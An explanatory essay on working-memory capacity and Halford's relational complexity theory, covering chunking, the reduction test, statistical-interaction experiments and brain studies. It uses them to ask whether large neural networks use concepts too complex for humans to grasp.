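# Working memory and relational complexity as limits on the concepts humans can grasp

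## Working memory, chunks and the question about machine concepts

Working memory is the small store that keeps information active while a person reasons with it. A listener uses it to connect the end of a long sentence with its beginning. According to *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), differences in capacity between people correlate with how well they understand language, reason and learn, and with their general intelligence.

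Psychologists have tried to measure the capacity of working memory since the 1950s. For a long time the usual figure was seven units, but many researchers now put it at about four. Relational complexity theory, developed by the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues, proposes a similar limit on reasoning, in which people can consider only about four interacting variables at once. If the theory is right, large neural networks may learn patterns that involve more interacting variables than anyone can consider at once, since nothing restricts them to the human limit. It is unclear whether a person could still come to grasp such patterns with training.

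### Storage and processing

In mental arithmetic, working memory holds some numbers while a person calculates with others. To add 79 and 86, most people first add the units, 9 and 6, to get 15. They keep the 5 for the end, carry the 1, and add it to 7 and 8 to get 16 tens, which makes the total 165. They have to remember the 7 and 8 while adding the units, and the 5 while adding the tens.

In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips use this sum to distinguish storage from processing. A person processes information when it constrains a decision they are making at that moment. The 9 and the 6 are processed together because changing either would change the answer, 15. The 5 is only stored until the last step, because it constrains nothing before then. Holding a short list in mind does not necessarily interfere with simultaneous reasoning, which suggests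 that storage and processing are partly distinct. The psychologist Alan Baddeley accordingly proposed two storage systems, one for images and one for short spoken sequences, and a "central executive" that does the processing.

The easiest way to measure the limit of working memory is to ask people to repeat a list of digits, but this mainly tests storage. A limit found this way applies to reasoning only if some further argument connects storage to reasoning.

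### Chunks and the number seven

The figure of seven comes from Miller (1956), who reached it after his first theory failed. He had supposed that people can hold a fixed number of bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and people can repeat back about seven digits, so the limit would be roughly 23 bits. People should then be able to repeat back 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three English words, at about ten bits each.

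J. R. M. Hayes tested the idea by reading lists aloud at one item per second and asking people to repeat them. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five words. The span shrank as each item carried more information, but by far less than the theory predicted. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a fixed number of items, almost regardless of how much information each contains. He called these items chunks.

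A chunk is a unit of information of any size that occupies one place in working memory. What counts as one chunk depends on what the person has already learned. Miller remarked that Hayes's five words could equally be fifteen speech sounds, and that they behave as five items because English speakers have learned them as words. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defines a chunk more exactly, as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use at the time. His example is the letter string "fbicbsibmirs". To most readers it is twelve letters and too long to repeat, but an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four chunks to remember. Even then the count is uncertain, because a person could pair the two government agencies and the two corporations.

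Miller himself did not put much weight on the number seven. It had also turned up in studies of how many loudnesses or pitches people can tell apart and how many dots they can count at a glance. He showed that the limit on telling loudnesses or pitches apart differs in kind from the limit on memory, and he suspected that the recurring seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

### Cowan's revision to four

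The figure of seven items can overstate working memory capacity because an ordinary memory-span test lets people rehearse the digits silently or group them, for example by hearing 1-4-9-2 as a date. Seven recalled digits may therefore be three or four chunks, plus any digits retained by rehearsal. In 1975 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent suggested that the seven reflected the combined output of two systems, each holding three or four items.

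Cowan gathered experiments that keep people from rehearsing items or grouping them into chunks. In some, the experimenter flashes a large array of items too briefly for either. In others, participants repeat a single word while the list is presented, so they cannot silently rehearse the items. Other evidence comes from tasks in which people suddenly become much slower and less accurate once they must hold more than about four items. Across these methods, the average person holds three to five chunks, which gives the familiar figure of about four.

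The agreement across methods is the best reason to take the figure seriously, but researchers who accept the limit grant that it appears only under carefully constrained circumstances. Cowan listed seven rival views, including that elapsed time rather than the number of items limits memory, that different kinds of material have separate capacities, and that every limit is specific to its task. Later work by Chen and Cowan shows how much the conditions matter. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. When people could rehearse and had to reproduce the exact order of a list, the limit seemed to be on the number of words instead, because eight single words and four learned pairs gave similar results.

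Researchers also disagree about what the "places" are. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. The "slots" theory gives working memory about four discrete places, each holding one item precisely, with no room for a fifth. The "resource" theory sets no fixed number. All items share one pool, so each added item makes every memory less precise, and four only roughly marks the point where performance becomes poor. Adding items hurts performance under both theories, but it is harder to speak of a strict limit under the resource theory.

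Oberauer offers a reason to expect that a limit on memory will also limit reasoning. He showed people lists of two to eight words, one after another in a row of frames, and then asked which word had been in a particular frame. People made more mistakes with longer lists, and in nearly all the additional mistakes they chose another word from the same list, not a word that hadn't appeared in it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each one had been. Oberauer calls the lost link a binding, a temporary connection between an item and its role, place or partner. He tested only twenty students in each of two versions of the experiment, but the results fit earlier findings that people who are good at maintaining bindings also do well on standard working-memory tests. Reasoning about something new requires new bindings between things and the roles they play, so a limit on bindings would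 cap the complexity of any new relational structure a person can build.

### What a neural network learns

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a long series of numbers, its internal activity, as it computes its output. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in this activity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept, and that changing the feature change the network's behaviour accordingly. Researchers often look for features as directions in the space of internal activity, because single artificial neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. In this sense a network "uses" a concept when its output depends on the matching feature, whether or not anything in the network resembles human thought.

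Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. They add that most research has examined concepts people readily understand, so little is known about the rest. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose coining new words so that people can learn the machines' concepts. Their proposal assumes that people can learn at least some of them. A concept without a name may be easy to grasp once someone names it. The stronger possibility at issue here is that people could not grasp some concepts however they were named and taught.

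### Using, checking and grasping

The word "understand" covers several abilities, and a person can have some without others. With 79 + 86, for example, someone can use the result by reading 165 off a calculator, or check it by subtracting 86 from 165 to get 79, without grasping the method. Someone who grasps the method can explain why the 1 moves to the tens column and what would happen if the units had added up to less than ten. In general, grasping a concept means being able to reason explicitly about how its parts relate.

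Mathematics now has large examples of the gap between checking a proof and grasping it. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that verify, step by step, proofs written in a formal language. OpenAI has released an AI-generated proof, with a Lean version, that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with smooth external forcing, can develop a singularity in finite time. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay prompted by this proof, argues that "establishing a result and understanding why it holds are distinct achievements". In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) distinguishes generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest it, and absorbing it into the standard theory of the field. He thinks there is a real possibility that mathematicians will soon have an important theorem whose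 proof a computer has confirmed but nobody can explain.

Tao worries mostly that proofs are piling up faster than experts can read them, and that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and rush through the novel ones. A patient reader may still come to understand a proof that nobody has understood so far, which makes it different from a proof that no reader could ever follow.

Checking a result sometimes also requires understanding it. In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory. Schwartz recalls in *vibe physics* that the first draft was ready after three days and looked professional, but the formula everything else depended on was wrong. He needed hours to establish this, and could do so only because he knew the field. The person running a proof assistant such as Lean needs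 no such knowledge, but most of science has no comparable tool.

### The argument

The case for a ceiling on what people can grasp of machine concepts has four premises.

1. People can consider only about four related variables at once in explicit reasoning.
2. Chunking, segmentation, tools and practice cannot bring every useful concept under that limit.
3. Grasping a concept requires explicit reasoning about its parts.
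4. Large models routinely use concepts that escape the workarounds.

Therefore some of the concepts that large models use are beyond human grasp, even after training.

Explicit reasoning means reasoning whose steps a person can state. The workarounds that people already use for complicated matters are recoding several variables as a single chunk, splitting a problem into steps taken in turn (segmentation), writing things down, handing part of the work to a computer, and practising. Nobody disputes that these help, but the premise is that they do not help with everything. Without it, the conclusion could not include the words "even after training". A limit that practice or good notation always got around would matter very little.

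The premise about grasping connects a limit on reasoning to a limit on understanding. Without it, long exposure might still give people a real grasp of patterns they couldn't spell out, despite the limit on explicit reasoning. The premise about large models is needed because a concept could exceed human capacity without any machine ever using it. One such concept inside a network would be enough for the conclusion as worded. For the limit to be important in practice, networks would have to use such concepts routinely, which is a stronger claim.

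Even if this conclusion is true, people could still rely on a machine's concept every day and confirm its predictions without being able to reason through it.

### Schwartz's version

Three years before his experiment with Claude, Schwartz had defended much the same conclusion in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), arguing that scientists who insist on explanations in human terms show an anthropocentric bias. The largest language models were growing about tenfold a year, while the humanoid brain took ten million years to triple in size. On so long a scale, he saw no reason for human cognition to be the measure of what can be understood. He thought physicists prize symmetry partly because it makes physics simpler for humans, who like to break their models into manageable blocks. Machines might have concepts more powerful than symmetry, he argued, and "These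 concepts may never be understandable to human beings." He added that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, and asked why we should expect machines to be able to explain everything to us.

Schwartz has kept to this view. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports a talk in which he suggested that humans may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess, and pointed out that machines can hold far more information in memory. Golubeva (2022), in *On interpretability in AI*, had already responded to the original essay by arguing that people build these machines and can engineer them to explain themselves.

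Schwartz reaches the conclusion by a different argument from the four premises. He argues from the difference in scale and the comparison with cats, and does not mention a limit of four variables. Neither the difference in scale nor the comparison identifies exactly what a human mind would be unable to do. His one worked example is more specific. Physicists can identify top quarks, which are unstable particles, by looking for known signs in their decay debris, such as evidence of a W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions, without being given any physical theory, identifies them significantly better. Researchers can extract from the network a few simple quantities that account for part of its success, but the network always outperforms those quantities, and Schwartz thinks its real power lies in the part they do not account for.

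The remainder could come from the network combining many variables in a way that does not break down into smaller pieces, which is the kind of concept the argument depends on. It could also come from the network adding up a long list of small corrections, each simple enough for a physicist to grasp. An advantage in accuracy would look the same in both cases.

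## Relational complexity as a count of variables considered together

Deciding between these two explanations of the top-quark network's accuracy requires a way to count the variables a person would have to consider together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed such a count, called relational complexity, in 1998. Miller had measured human capacity in chunks. Halford and colleagues kept the chunk but argued that connections between items limit reasoning more than the number of items does, so capacity for reasoning depends on how complex a relation people can process at once.

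### Relations and their arguments

Halford and colleagues illustrate the count with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, a list of pairs, each matching an amount of money with a restaurant, captures the whole rule. Now suppose the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when the person has plenty of money. Pairs are no longer enough, because the effect of importance depends on money. Each line of the list now needs an amount of money, a level of importance and a restaurant. If hunger also makes people spend freely unless they are really poor, each line needs four entries.

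Mathematicians call such a list a relation and its columns the relation's arguments. The number of arguments is the relation's arity. An *n*-ary relation is a subset of S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, the set of all combinations that take one member from each of *n* sets. "Larger than" is a binary relation that contains the pair (cat, mouse) but not the pair (mouse, cat). If every variable has ten possible values, there are 100 possible combinations for a binary relation and 10,000 for a quaternary relation.

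| Relation | Arguments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 1 | Fido is large |
| Binary | 2 | A whale is larger than a dolphin; money determines the restaurant |
| Ternary | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5; money and importance jointly determine the restaurant |
| Quaternary | 4 | 3/6 = 4/8; money, importance and hunger jointly determine the restaurant |

The restaurant itself counts as a variable, so three factors that act jointly make a quaternary relation. Likewise, in statistics, an interaction between three factors relates three independent variables to one dependent variable. Interaction order, the usual measure for neural networks, counts only the inputs, so a human limit of four related variables corresponds to an interaction order of three.

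Proportion, a/b = c/d, is the standard example of a quaternary relation. A person who knows any three of the terms can work out the fourth, and one who knows all four can check whether the proportion holds. The effect of changing one term depends on the other three. In 3/6 = 4/8, for instance, doubling the 3 breaks the equality, and doubling the 6, doubling the 4 or halving the 8 restores it.

Only things that vary add to the count. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, their reply to commentators on the theory, Halford, Wilson and Phillips compare two sets of equations to solve for x. The first set includes x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7 and x + 4 = 8, and the second includes x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8 and x + 1 = 5. Every equation has five symbols, but in the first set the added number, the total and x all vary, so the relational complexity is three. In the second set the added number is always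 1, so the complexity is two.

### The hardest step

Most tasks take several steps, and the theory rates a task by its most complex step. Counting the peas in a box may take hundreds of steps, but each one only adds one pea to a running total, so the task is long but not complex. A task's relational complexity is the number of interacting variables that a person must represent together at the hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available to humans. The last condition reflects how people behave, since they use the least complex representation that is adequate for the task, according to *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies the theory to patients' planning.

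Under the theory, a person can put eight objects in order of size by building the order gradually, without the eight-place relation that two critics, Chalmers and McGonigle, took the theory to require. Someone who learns that A is larger than C, and then that A is larger than B, has two possible orders, ABC and ACB. Learning that B is larger than C leaves only ABC. The person can add each later object in the same way, and no decision involves more than three objects.

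Under this definition, a task's complexity also depends on how people do it, which the task's formal structure does not determine. The psychologist John Sweller used a puzzle roughly like this: if the day five days after the day before yesterday is a Friday, what day is tomorrow? With the days numbered from Sunday as 1, and x standing for tomorrow, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. People who have learned algebra simplify this to x + 2 = 6 and get 4, or Wednesday. None of their steps involves more than two numbers and a result. The worded version has the same structure but is much harder, because people must work out how all its parts fit together before they can split it into steps.

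The difference between carrying out a procedure and planning it also applies to proportions. To check whether 4/8 = 12/24, a person can calculate that 4/8 is 0.5, then that 12/24 is 0.5, and compare the results. Each division relates only three variables, so the check never involves four at once. Halford and colleagues argue that a person who plans this procedure, or understands why it works, must still represent the whole proportion. On their account, the procedure is enough to use and check proportions but not to understand them.

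Because complexity depends on strategy, a researcher could explain away people's success at a task that looks too complex for them by saying afterwards that they must have chunked some variables or split the task into steps. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone called chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". Halford and colleagues answer that people cannot process interacting variables one after another, and that a formal test shows which variables interact. This answers only part of the objection, because the test can show that a relation does not split but not which strategy people use on a task that does. Researchers have to establish the strategy separately, before they predict how hard the task will be.

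A second criticism is that the count leaves out some of the effort. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* praises the measure but points out that people must also keep in mind things that they will need only later and that do not yet interact with anything. Halford and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty also depends on expertise, problem-solving skill and the availability of memory.

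### The reduction test

The formal test is to split a relation into smaller relations, put these back together, and see whether the original returns. Halford and colleagues demonstrate it on a record of three facts, the first being that John played tennis at the school:

| Person | Game | Place |
|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school |
| John | soccer | park |
| Mark | soccer | park |

Suppose John played tennis at school and soccer in the park, and Mark played soccer in the park. These facts involve three variables (person, game and place), but the relation is effectively binary because it can be rebuilt from two lists of pairs. The first list records who played what: John–tennis, John–soccer, Mark–soccer. The second records where each game was played: tennis–school, soccer–park. Each game has only one place, so matching the pairs by game gives the original three facts and no others.

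Now add a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school. The list of who played what stays the same, but the list of games and places gains the pair soccer–school. Rejoining the lists now produces five triples:

| Person | Game | Place | In the original facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school | yes |
| John | soccer | park | yes |
| John | soccer | school | **no** |
| Mark | soccer | park | yes |
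| Mark | soccer | school | yes |

John never played soccer at the school. The test treats the facts as a complete record, so anything missing from them is false. The two lists have lost the information that would exclude this triple, and splitting the facts in other ways does not help. If the two lists share the person, rejoining them yields the falsehood that John played tennis at the park. If they share the place, the result is again that John played soccer at the school. The relation is ternary because even all three lists of pairs together would not exclude the false triple. John did play soccer, he did play at the school, and someone did play soccer at the school.

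With the first three facts, the game alone is enough to predict the place. After the fourth, soccer could be played at either place, so predicting the place also requires knowing the person. The number of columns stays the same, and only the pattern of dependence changes. The test therefore does not apply to a single fact. "John played cricket at the oval on Sunday" mentions four things but does not show whether any of them depends on the others, so Halford and colleagues call its complexity indeterminate.

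An appendix to a paper by Halford and colleagues contrasts two mathematical relations. The relation a > b > c can be split into the pairs a > b, b > c and a > c, which together restore it exactly. The relation x > yz, for positive whole numbers and fractions, cannot be split this way. For any y and z, some x is larger than their product, and for any x and either factor, some value of the other factor is small enough to make the statement true. Every pair of values is therefore possible, and recombining the pairs would admit every triple, including the false claim that 1 > 2 × 3. The pairs carry no information about the relation, which exists only among all three numbers together.

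Halford and colleagues define psychological complexity by how people can actually split and rejoin a relation, because a relation that can be formally split into simpler ones may still be hard for people to split. The complexity of a relation that cannot be formally split is more certain, since no strategy will reduce it to simpler relations without losing information. Chunking can still make such a relation easier to handle, but it hides some of the connections.

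### Transitive inference

Someone who learns that Anna is taller than Ben, and that Ben is taller than Carl, can conclude that Anna is taller than Carl. Psychologists call this a transitive inference. The relation "taller than" is binary, because it relates two people, but Halford and colleagues argue that the inference is ternary, because it is itself a relation whose three arguments are the two premises and the conclusion.

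Take four people, A, B, C and D, from tallest to shortest. The valid inferences are:

| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A > B | B > C | A > C |
| A > B | B > D | A > D |
| A > C | C > D | A > D |
| B > C | C > D | B > D |

The table can also be split into two lists that share the second premise. The premise C > D occurs twice, leading to A > D when it follows A > C and to B > D when it follows B > C. Rejoining the lists mixes up these cases and produces lines such as "A is taller than C, C is taller than D, therefore B is taller than D". The conclusion happens to be true of these four people, but it does not follow, because neither premise mentions B. The other two ways of splitting the table into two lists also produce invalid inferences, so the table counts as ternary by the paper's test. The result is weaker than for the four facts about games, however, because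 all three lists of pairs together would restore the table exactly. The third list pairs first premises with conclusions, and it would exclude the invalid line because no valid line leads from A > C to B > D.

A person making the inference also has to combine the premises. "John is smarter than Stan" puts John first or second of the three, and "Tom is smarter than John" puts him second or third. Together, the premises put him second, with Tom first and Stan last. Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Working Memory in the Subsymbolic–Symbolic Transition*, describe the person as assigning the three names to the top, middle and bottom positions, which requires three bindings at once. The load is greatest at this point. Once all three are in order, the person can ignore the middle one, and the conclusion is only a binary relation.

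A task can involve two premises without requiring a person to consider them together. A child who builds a tower from the instructions "green above blue" and "red above green" can follow one instruction at a time. A child who uses the same instructions to say, before building, whether red or blue will be higher has to combine them, so only the second task is ternary.

The analysis depends on treating whole premises as the arguments. If people are the arguments instead, the order a > b > c splits without loss into two lists, a > b and b > c. In *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* (2009), Phillips, Wilson and Halford, who had proposed the theory eleven years earlier, compared transitive inference with class inclusion, the understanding that a shop has more fruit than apples. Relational complexity theory rates both as ternary, but transitive inference combines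 two relations between individual things, while class inclusion combines three relations between groups. The three researchers conceded that the analysis requires assumptions about its units, that these assumptions need justifying, and that it is hard to see how the analysis of one task leads to the other.

Later researchers have counted complexity in yet another way. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence* (2026) counts the comparisons that a person has to combine. In the task it analyses, people judge whether three numbers are the same, ascending or all different. The study rates "ascending" as binary, because a person can check 4, 5, 6 by comparing 4 with 5 and 5 with 6. It rates "all different" as ternary, because a person must compare all three pairs. Those three comparisons together establish that the numbers are all different, just as the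 appendix's three pairs restore a > b > c. The four facts about games and the relation x > yz are ternary in a stricter sense, because no set of pairs can replace them. An argument about concepts that people could not grasp even with training needs relations of this stricter kind, since people can learn to make comparisons one at a time.

### Rewriting everything as pairs

One objection to this measure is that any relation can seemingly be turned into a binary one. The method is to name each event, such as JTS for "John played tennis at the school", and then list only pairs of an event and a participant: JTS–John, JTS–tennis, JTS–school, and so on for the other events. Every fact can be recovered from this list, including the four that failed the test, and the method works for relations of any arity. If it were legitimate, no relation would have a complexity above two.

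Halford and colleagues reply that the pairs are useful only after somebody has made up the names. To decide that JTS stands for John, tennis and the school, a person has to consider all three together, which is the ternary task the trick was supposed to avoid. A person could try to build names from pairs, with JT for John and tennis, but this fails if John plays tennis at both the school and the park, because JT would then stand for two different events. They also think people are unlikely to have suitable names ready when they meet a new task.

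They raise a further problem with using the names. Suppose someone has to remember that John loves Mary and Tom loves Wendy. If they remember only that John and Tom love someone, and that Mary and Wendy are loved, they cannot tell who loves whom. Labelling the two facts 1 and 2 removes the confusion, but the label 1 does not show that fact 1 involves John, so the person may have to search every fact to find out whom John loves. People do not seem to store arithmetic with a separate label for every sum. They find 2 + 3 = 5 by asking what 2 and 3 make. Labels that reflected the contents of each fact would be easier to search, but they would resemble one another and so be easier to confuse. The proposed solution is to identify each fact by its components linked together, which brings back the relation that the labels were meant to replace.

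The reply is convincing for someone who has to work out a new relation alone, but weaker when another person or a machine has already supplied the names. A reader with a numbered list of events can look up who took part in event 3, then which game it was, then where it took place, one pair at a time. This reader can answer questions about single events but may still be unable to explain how person, game and place depend on one another. So naming events does not show that every concept is simple, but it does show that good names can remove much of the need to consider several variables together.

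### Which kinds of thinking the limit covers

Halford, Wilson and Phillips apply their limit only to what they call higher cognition, which includes reasoning, memory operations and understanding language. Here a person works with an explicit representation of a relation. The parts stay distinct, and a person can start from any of them, so someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 can also work out what to add to 3 to get 5. The person can also change the relation at will, for instance by multiplying the same numbers instead of adding them, without relearning the task.

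The proposed limit on relational complexity does not apply to vision and other specialised systems, which psychologists call modules. A module has a high capacity but accepts only one kind of input, such as the pattern of light on the retina, and deliberate thought can do little to alter how it works. The exemption is needed because the amount of computation in a task is a poor guide to how hard the task feels. Some problems in vision are intractable in the general case, meaning that the time any known method needs grows explosively with problem size, yet people see without noticeable effort. Mental arithmetic takes very little computation, but people find it demanding.

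Halford and colleagues also exempt learned associations. Experimenters can train a pigeon to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then offer it B and D, a pair it has never seen. The pigeon tends to choose B, as if it had reasoned that B ranks above D. Models explain this well by assuming only that the bird acquires stronger preferences for some items than for others, without any representation of the order. The pigeon's choice is therefore no evidence that it can process a ternary relation.

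The limit thus applies when people try to reason about how variables depend on one another. They might still respond correctly to patterns of more than four interacting variables by perception or habit, without grasping those dependencies.

These exemptions could become another loophole, since a defender of the theory could attribute any surprising success to a module. Halford and colleagues faced this objection over infants. Six-month-olds can recognise when one event causes another, which looks like processing a binary relation, an ability the theory does not attribute to children that young. They replied that the infants were probably using a perceptual module, as Leslie and Keeble, the psychologists who ran the experiment, had suggested. They added that such a module could not support planning or analogies, and that thought could not modify it from one moment to the next. Other researchers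 can test for these abilities, so they need not accept an exemption just because the theory requires it.

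## Experiments on the four-variable limit

To test whether people can consider only about four variables at once, experimenters have to keep them from using strategies that reduce the number they must consider together. Most people split a complicated problem into steps without being told to, or treat familiar parts as one unit, as a baker does with creaming butter, sugar and egg. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, therefore used problems that leave little room for either strategy. Participants interpreted statistical interactions, which cannot be understood one factor at a time.

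### What a statistical interaction is

Suppose a bakery asks customers to rate its cakes out of ten. Every cake is fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, and iced or plain, and the average ratings are as follows:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain chocolate | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 5 | 2 |

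Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Among the iced cakes, freshness matters more for carrot than for chocolate, which is a two-way interaction. Among the plain cakes, freshness matters more for chocolate. This reversal is a three-way interaction, because how flavour changes the effect of freshness depends on whether the cake is iced.

Leaving out any one factor hides the pattern. Chocolate and carrot cakes both score 7.5 fresh and 4.5 frozen when averaged over icing, so flavour seems to make no difference. Averaged over flavour, icing seems to make no difference either. Averaged over freshness, all four combinations of flavour and icing score 6. Together, the three summaries show only that customers rate fresh cakes three points higher than frozen ones. Nobody could rebuild the original table from them, just as the lists of pairs in the reduction test could not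 restore the four facts about games. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue that some tasks are demanding however people approach them because each factor alters the effects of the others, so people have to interpret them jointly.

A four-way interaction adds another factor that changes the three-way pattern, such as whether the customers are hungry. If each factor has two values, showing a four-way interaction requires 16 ratings, and showing a five-way one requires 32.

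### The 2005 experiment

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who already knew how to read the kind of data used in the experiment. Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic with an incomplete verbal description, and the participant had to choose the wording that matched the graph. The graphs showed interactions among two to five factors. The researchers timed each answer and then asked participants how confident they were.

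A graph of a more complex interaction also has more bars, which could by themselves make it harder to understand. To control for this, the researchers compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, so that both had eight bars in total and about the same amount of text. They compared a four-way interaction with two three-way interactions in the same way.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and less confident in their answers. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Some said things like "I just lost track", according to the journal's press release, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). The researchers concluded that people can consider at most four related variables. The participants were experienced with such graphs, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the results.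 However, the study was small, and a group average does not show how much individuals differed.

The comparison between graphs with equal numbers of bars also makes it unlikely that the harder problems were harder only because they took more work. One way to analyse an interaction is by repeated subtraction, first between paired bars, then between the resulting differences, and so on. This takes 14 subtractions for two three-way interactions and 15 for one four-way interaction.

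However, the problems in this comparison also differ in how many partial results a person has to remember. Someone who does the subtractions in the order that needs the least memory still has to hold up to two earlier results in mind for a three-way problem, three for a four-way problem and four for a five-way problem. Cowan estimated that people can hold three to five chunks, so a simple storage limit would make performance collapse at about the same point. The participant who said "I kept losing information" may have run into this limit. The difference between the two explanations matters for the ceiling argument because people can get round a storage limit by writing the partial results down, whereas a limit on considering variables together might remain even then.

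### Four variables or five

The experiment appears to confirm the figure of four from 1998, but the method of counting variables differs between the two studies. In 1998 Halford and colleagues counted the outcome (the rating in the bakery example) as a variable, so a three-way interaction involved four variables. By that count, the four-way interactions of 2005 involve five variables and the five-way interactions involve six.

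The 2005 paper's count is lower because the researchers wrote descriptions that encouraged participants to treat the difference between a pair of bars as a single thing, such as a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones. This preference combines the rating with one of the factors, so a four-way interaction relates four variables (preference, flavour, icing and hunger). In the announcement from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford said the four-way problems require "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars", which he said amounts to a four-dimensional task.

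The two counts compare as follows:

| Interaction | Variables, counting the rating (1998) | Variables, with a preference as one unit (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 3 | 2 |
| Three-way | 4 | 3 |
| Four-way | 5 | 4 |
| Five-way | 6 | 5 |

The experiment therefore supports a limit of exactly four if the rating is part of the preference, and five if the rating counts separately. The measure is supposed to assume the least demanding strategy available, which favours the 2005 count. Interaction order avoids this problem because it counts only the inputs. Based on the 2005 results, the human limit is an interaction order of three for reliable performance and four at most.

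### Sentences, puzzles and aircraft

The graphs might be unusual, so evidence from other tasks is important. Halford and colleagues discuss an example from language, the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", which is grammatical but very hard to follow. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. The reader has to work out who saw, who met, who slept, whom the man saw and whom the girl met, and cannot settle any of these five roles with confidence before the end of the sentence.

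"The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" reports the same events with the same verbs, and most readers understand it immediately because they can process one clause at a time. The difficulty therefore comes from having to assign the roles together. Halford and colleagues point out that people normally break sentences into parts wherever they can, and that psychologists study these odd sentences because they can't be broken up this way. The sentences don't show that the limit is exactly four, because English speakers rarely meet them and have had little chance to develop a strategy for them, and a reader also has to remember three nouns before reaching the first verb.

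In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, discs of different sizes sit on three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With two discs, the player has to move the small disc to the spare peg so that the large one can go to the target. This plan relates two discs and two destinations, which makes four variables. With three discs there are six, because the player also has to move the smallest disc off the middle one. Players can reduce the number to four by treating the two smaller discs as one stack, then working out separately how to move that stack.

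Other psychologists explain the difficulty of puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi by the number of goals nested inside one another. Halford and colleagues reply that relational complexity covers this measure and also applies to tasks without nested goals. That may be an advantage of their theory, but the Tower of Hanoi does little to show which measure is right, since both predict that deeper plans are harder.

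Halford also helped to apply the measure to air traffic control. Two aircraft at the same height on crossing routes will reach the crossing together if distance divided by speed is the same for both. This is a proportion, and so a quaternary relation. For example, an aircraft 60 kilometres away at 600 kilometres an hour and another 80 kilometres away at 800 will both arrive in six minutes. A controller with enough time can calculate one arrival time and then the other. Halford worried that overloaded workers may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and make a wrong decision. Here, the controller might compare only the distances and assume that the nearer aircraft will pass first. The example shows why a limit would matter at work, but it assumes the limit and does not test it.

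### Brain recordings and differences between people

In *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) looked for relational complexity in the brain using puzzles similar to small sudokus. Each puzzle was a four-by-four grid in which every shape could appear only once in each row and column, and participants had to work out which shape belonged in a marked square. Binary puzzles required only a single row or column, ternary puzzles required one row and one column together, and quaternary puzzles required several of each. Participants could solve every puzzle in a single step, so the harder ones did not require them to remember more partial results, which avoids the main weakness of the graph experiment.

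The researchers scanned 40 people with functional MRI (fMRI), which shows where brain activity changes, and recorded 45 others with EEG, which measures electrical signals at the scalp and shows when activity changes. They then tested whether puzzles of the same complexity produced similar patterns of activity. The similarity was widespread but strongest in networks used for attention and deliberate control, and it emerged between 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after the puzzle appeared. In those networks, relational complexity explained what the fMRI and EEG data had in common better than a rival model based on mental effort did.

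The study supports the idea that relational complexity measures something more specific than difficulty. It cannot show where the limit lies, because the hardest puzzles related only four variables. A test of the limit would need puzzles that relate five variables and that participants could not simplify.

People also differ in how well they handle relational complexity. Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, gave 787 twins and siblings aged 15 to 29 three tasks that increased in relational complexity. One used sentences, one asked participants to put letters in order from a set of premises, and one used the same kind of grid puzzle. Correlations between scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.40 to 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, as one would expect if the tasks drew on both a shared ability and separate skills.

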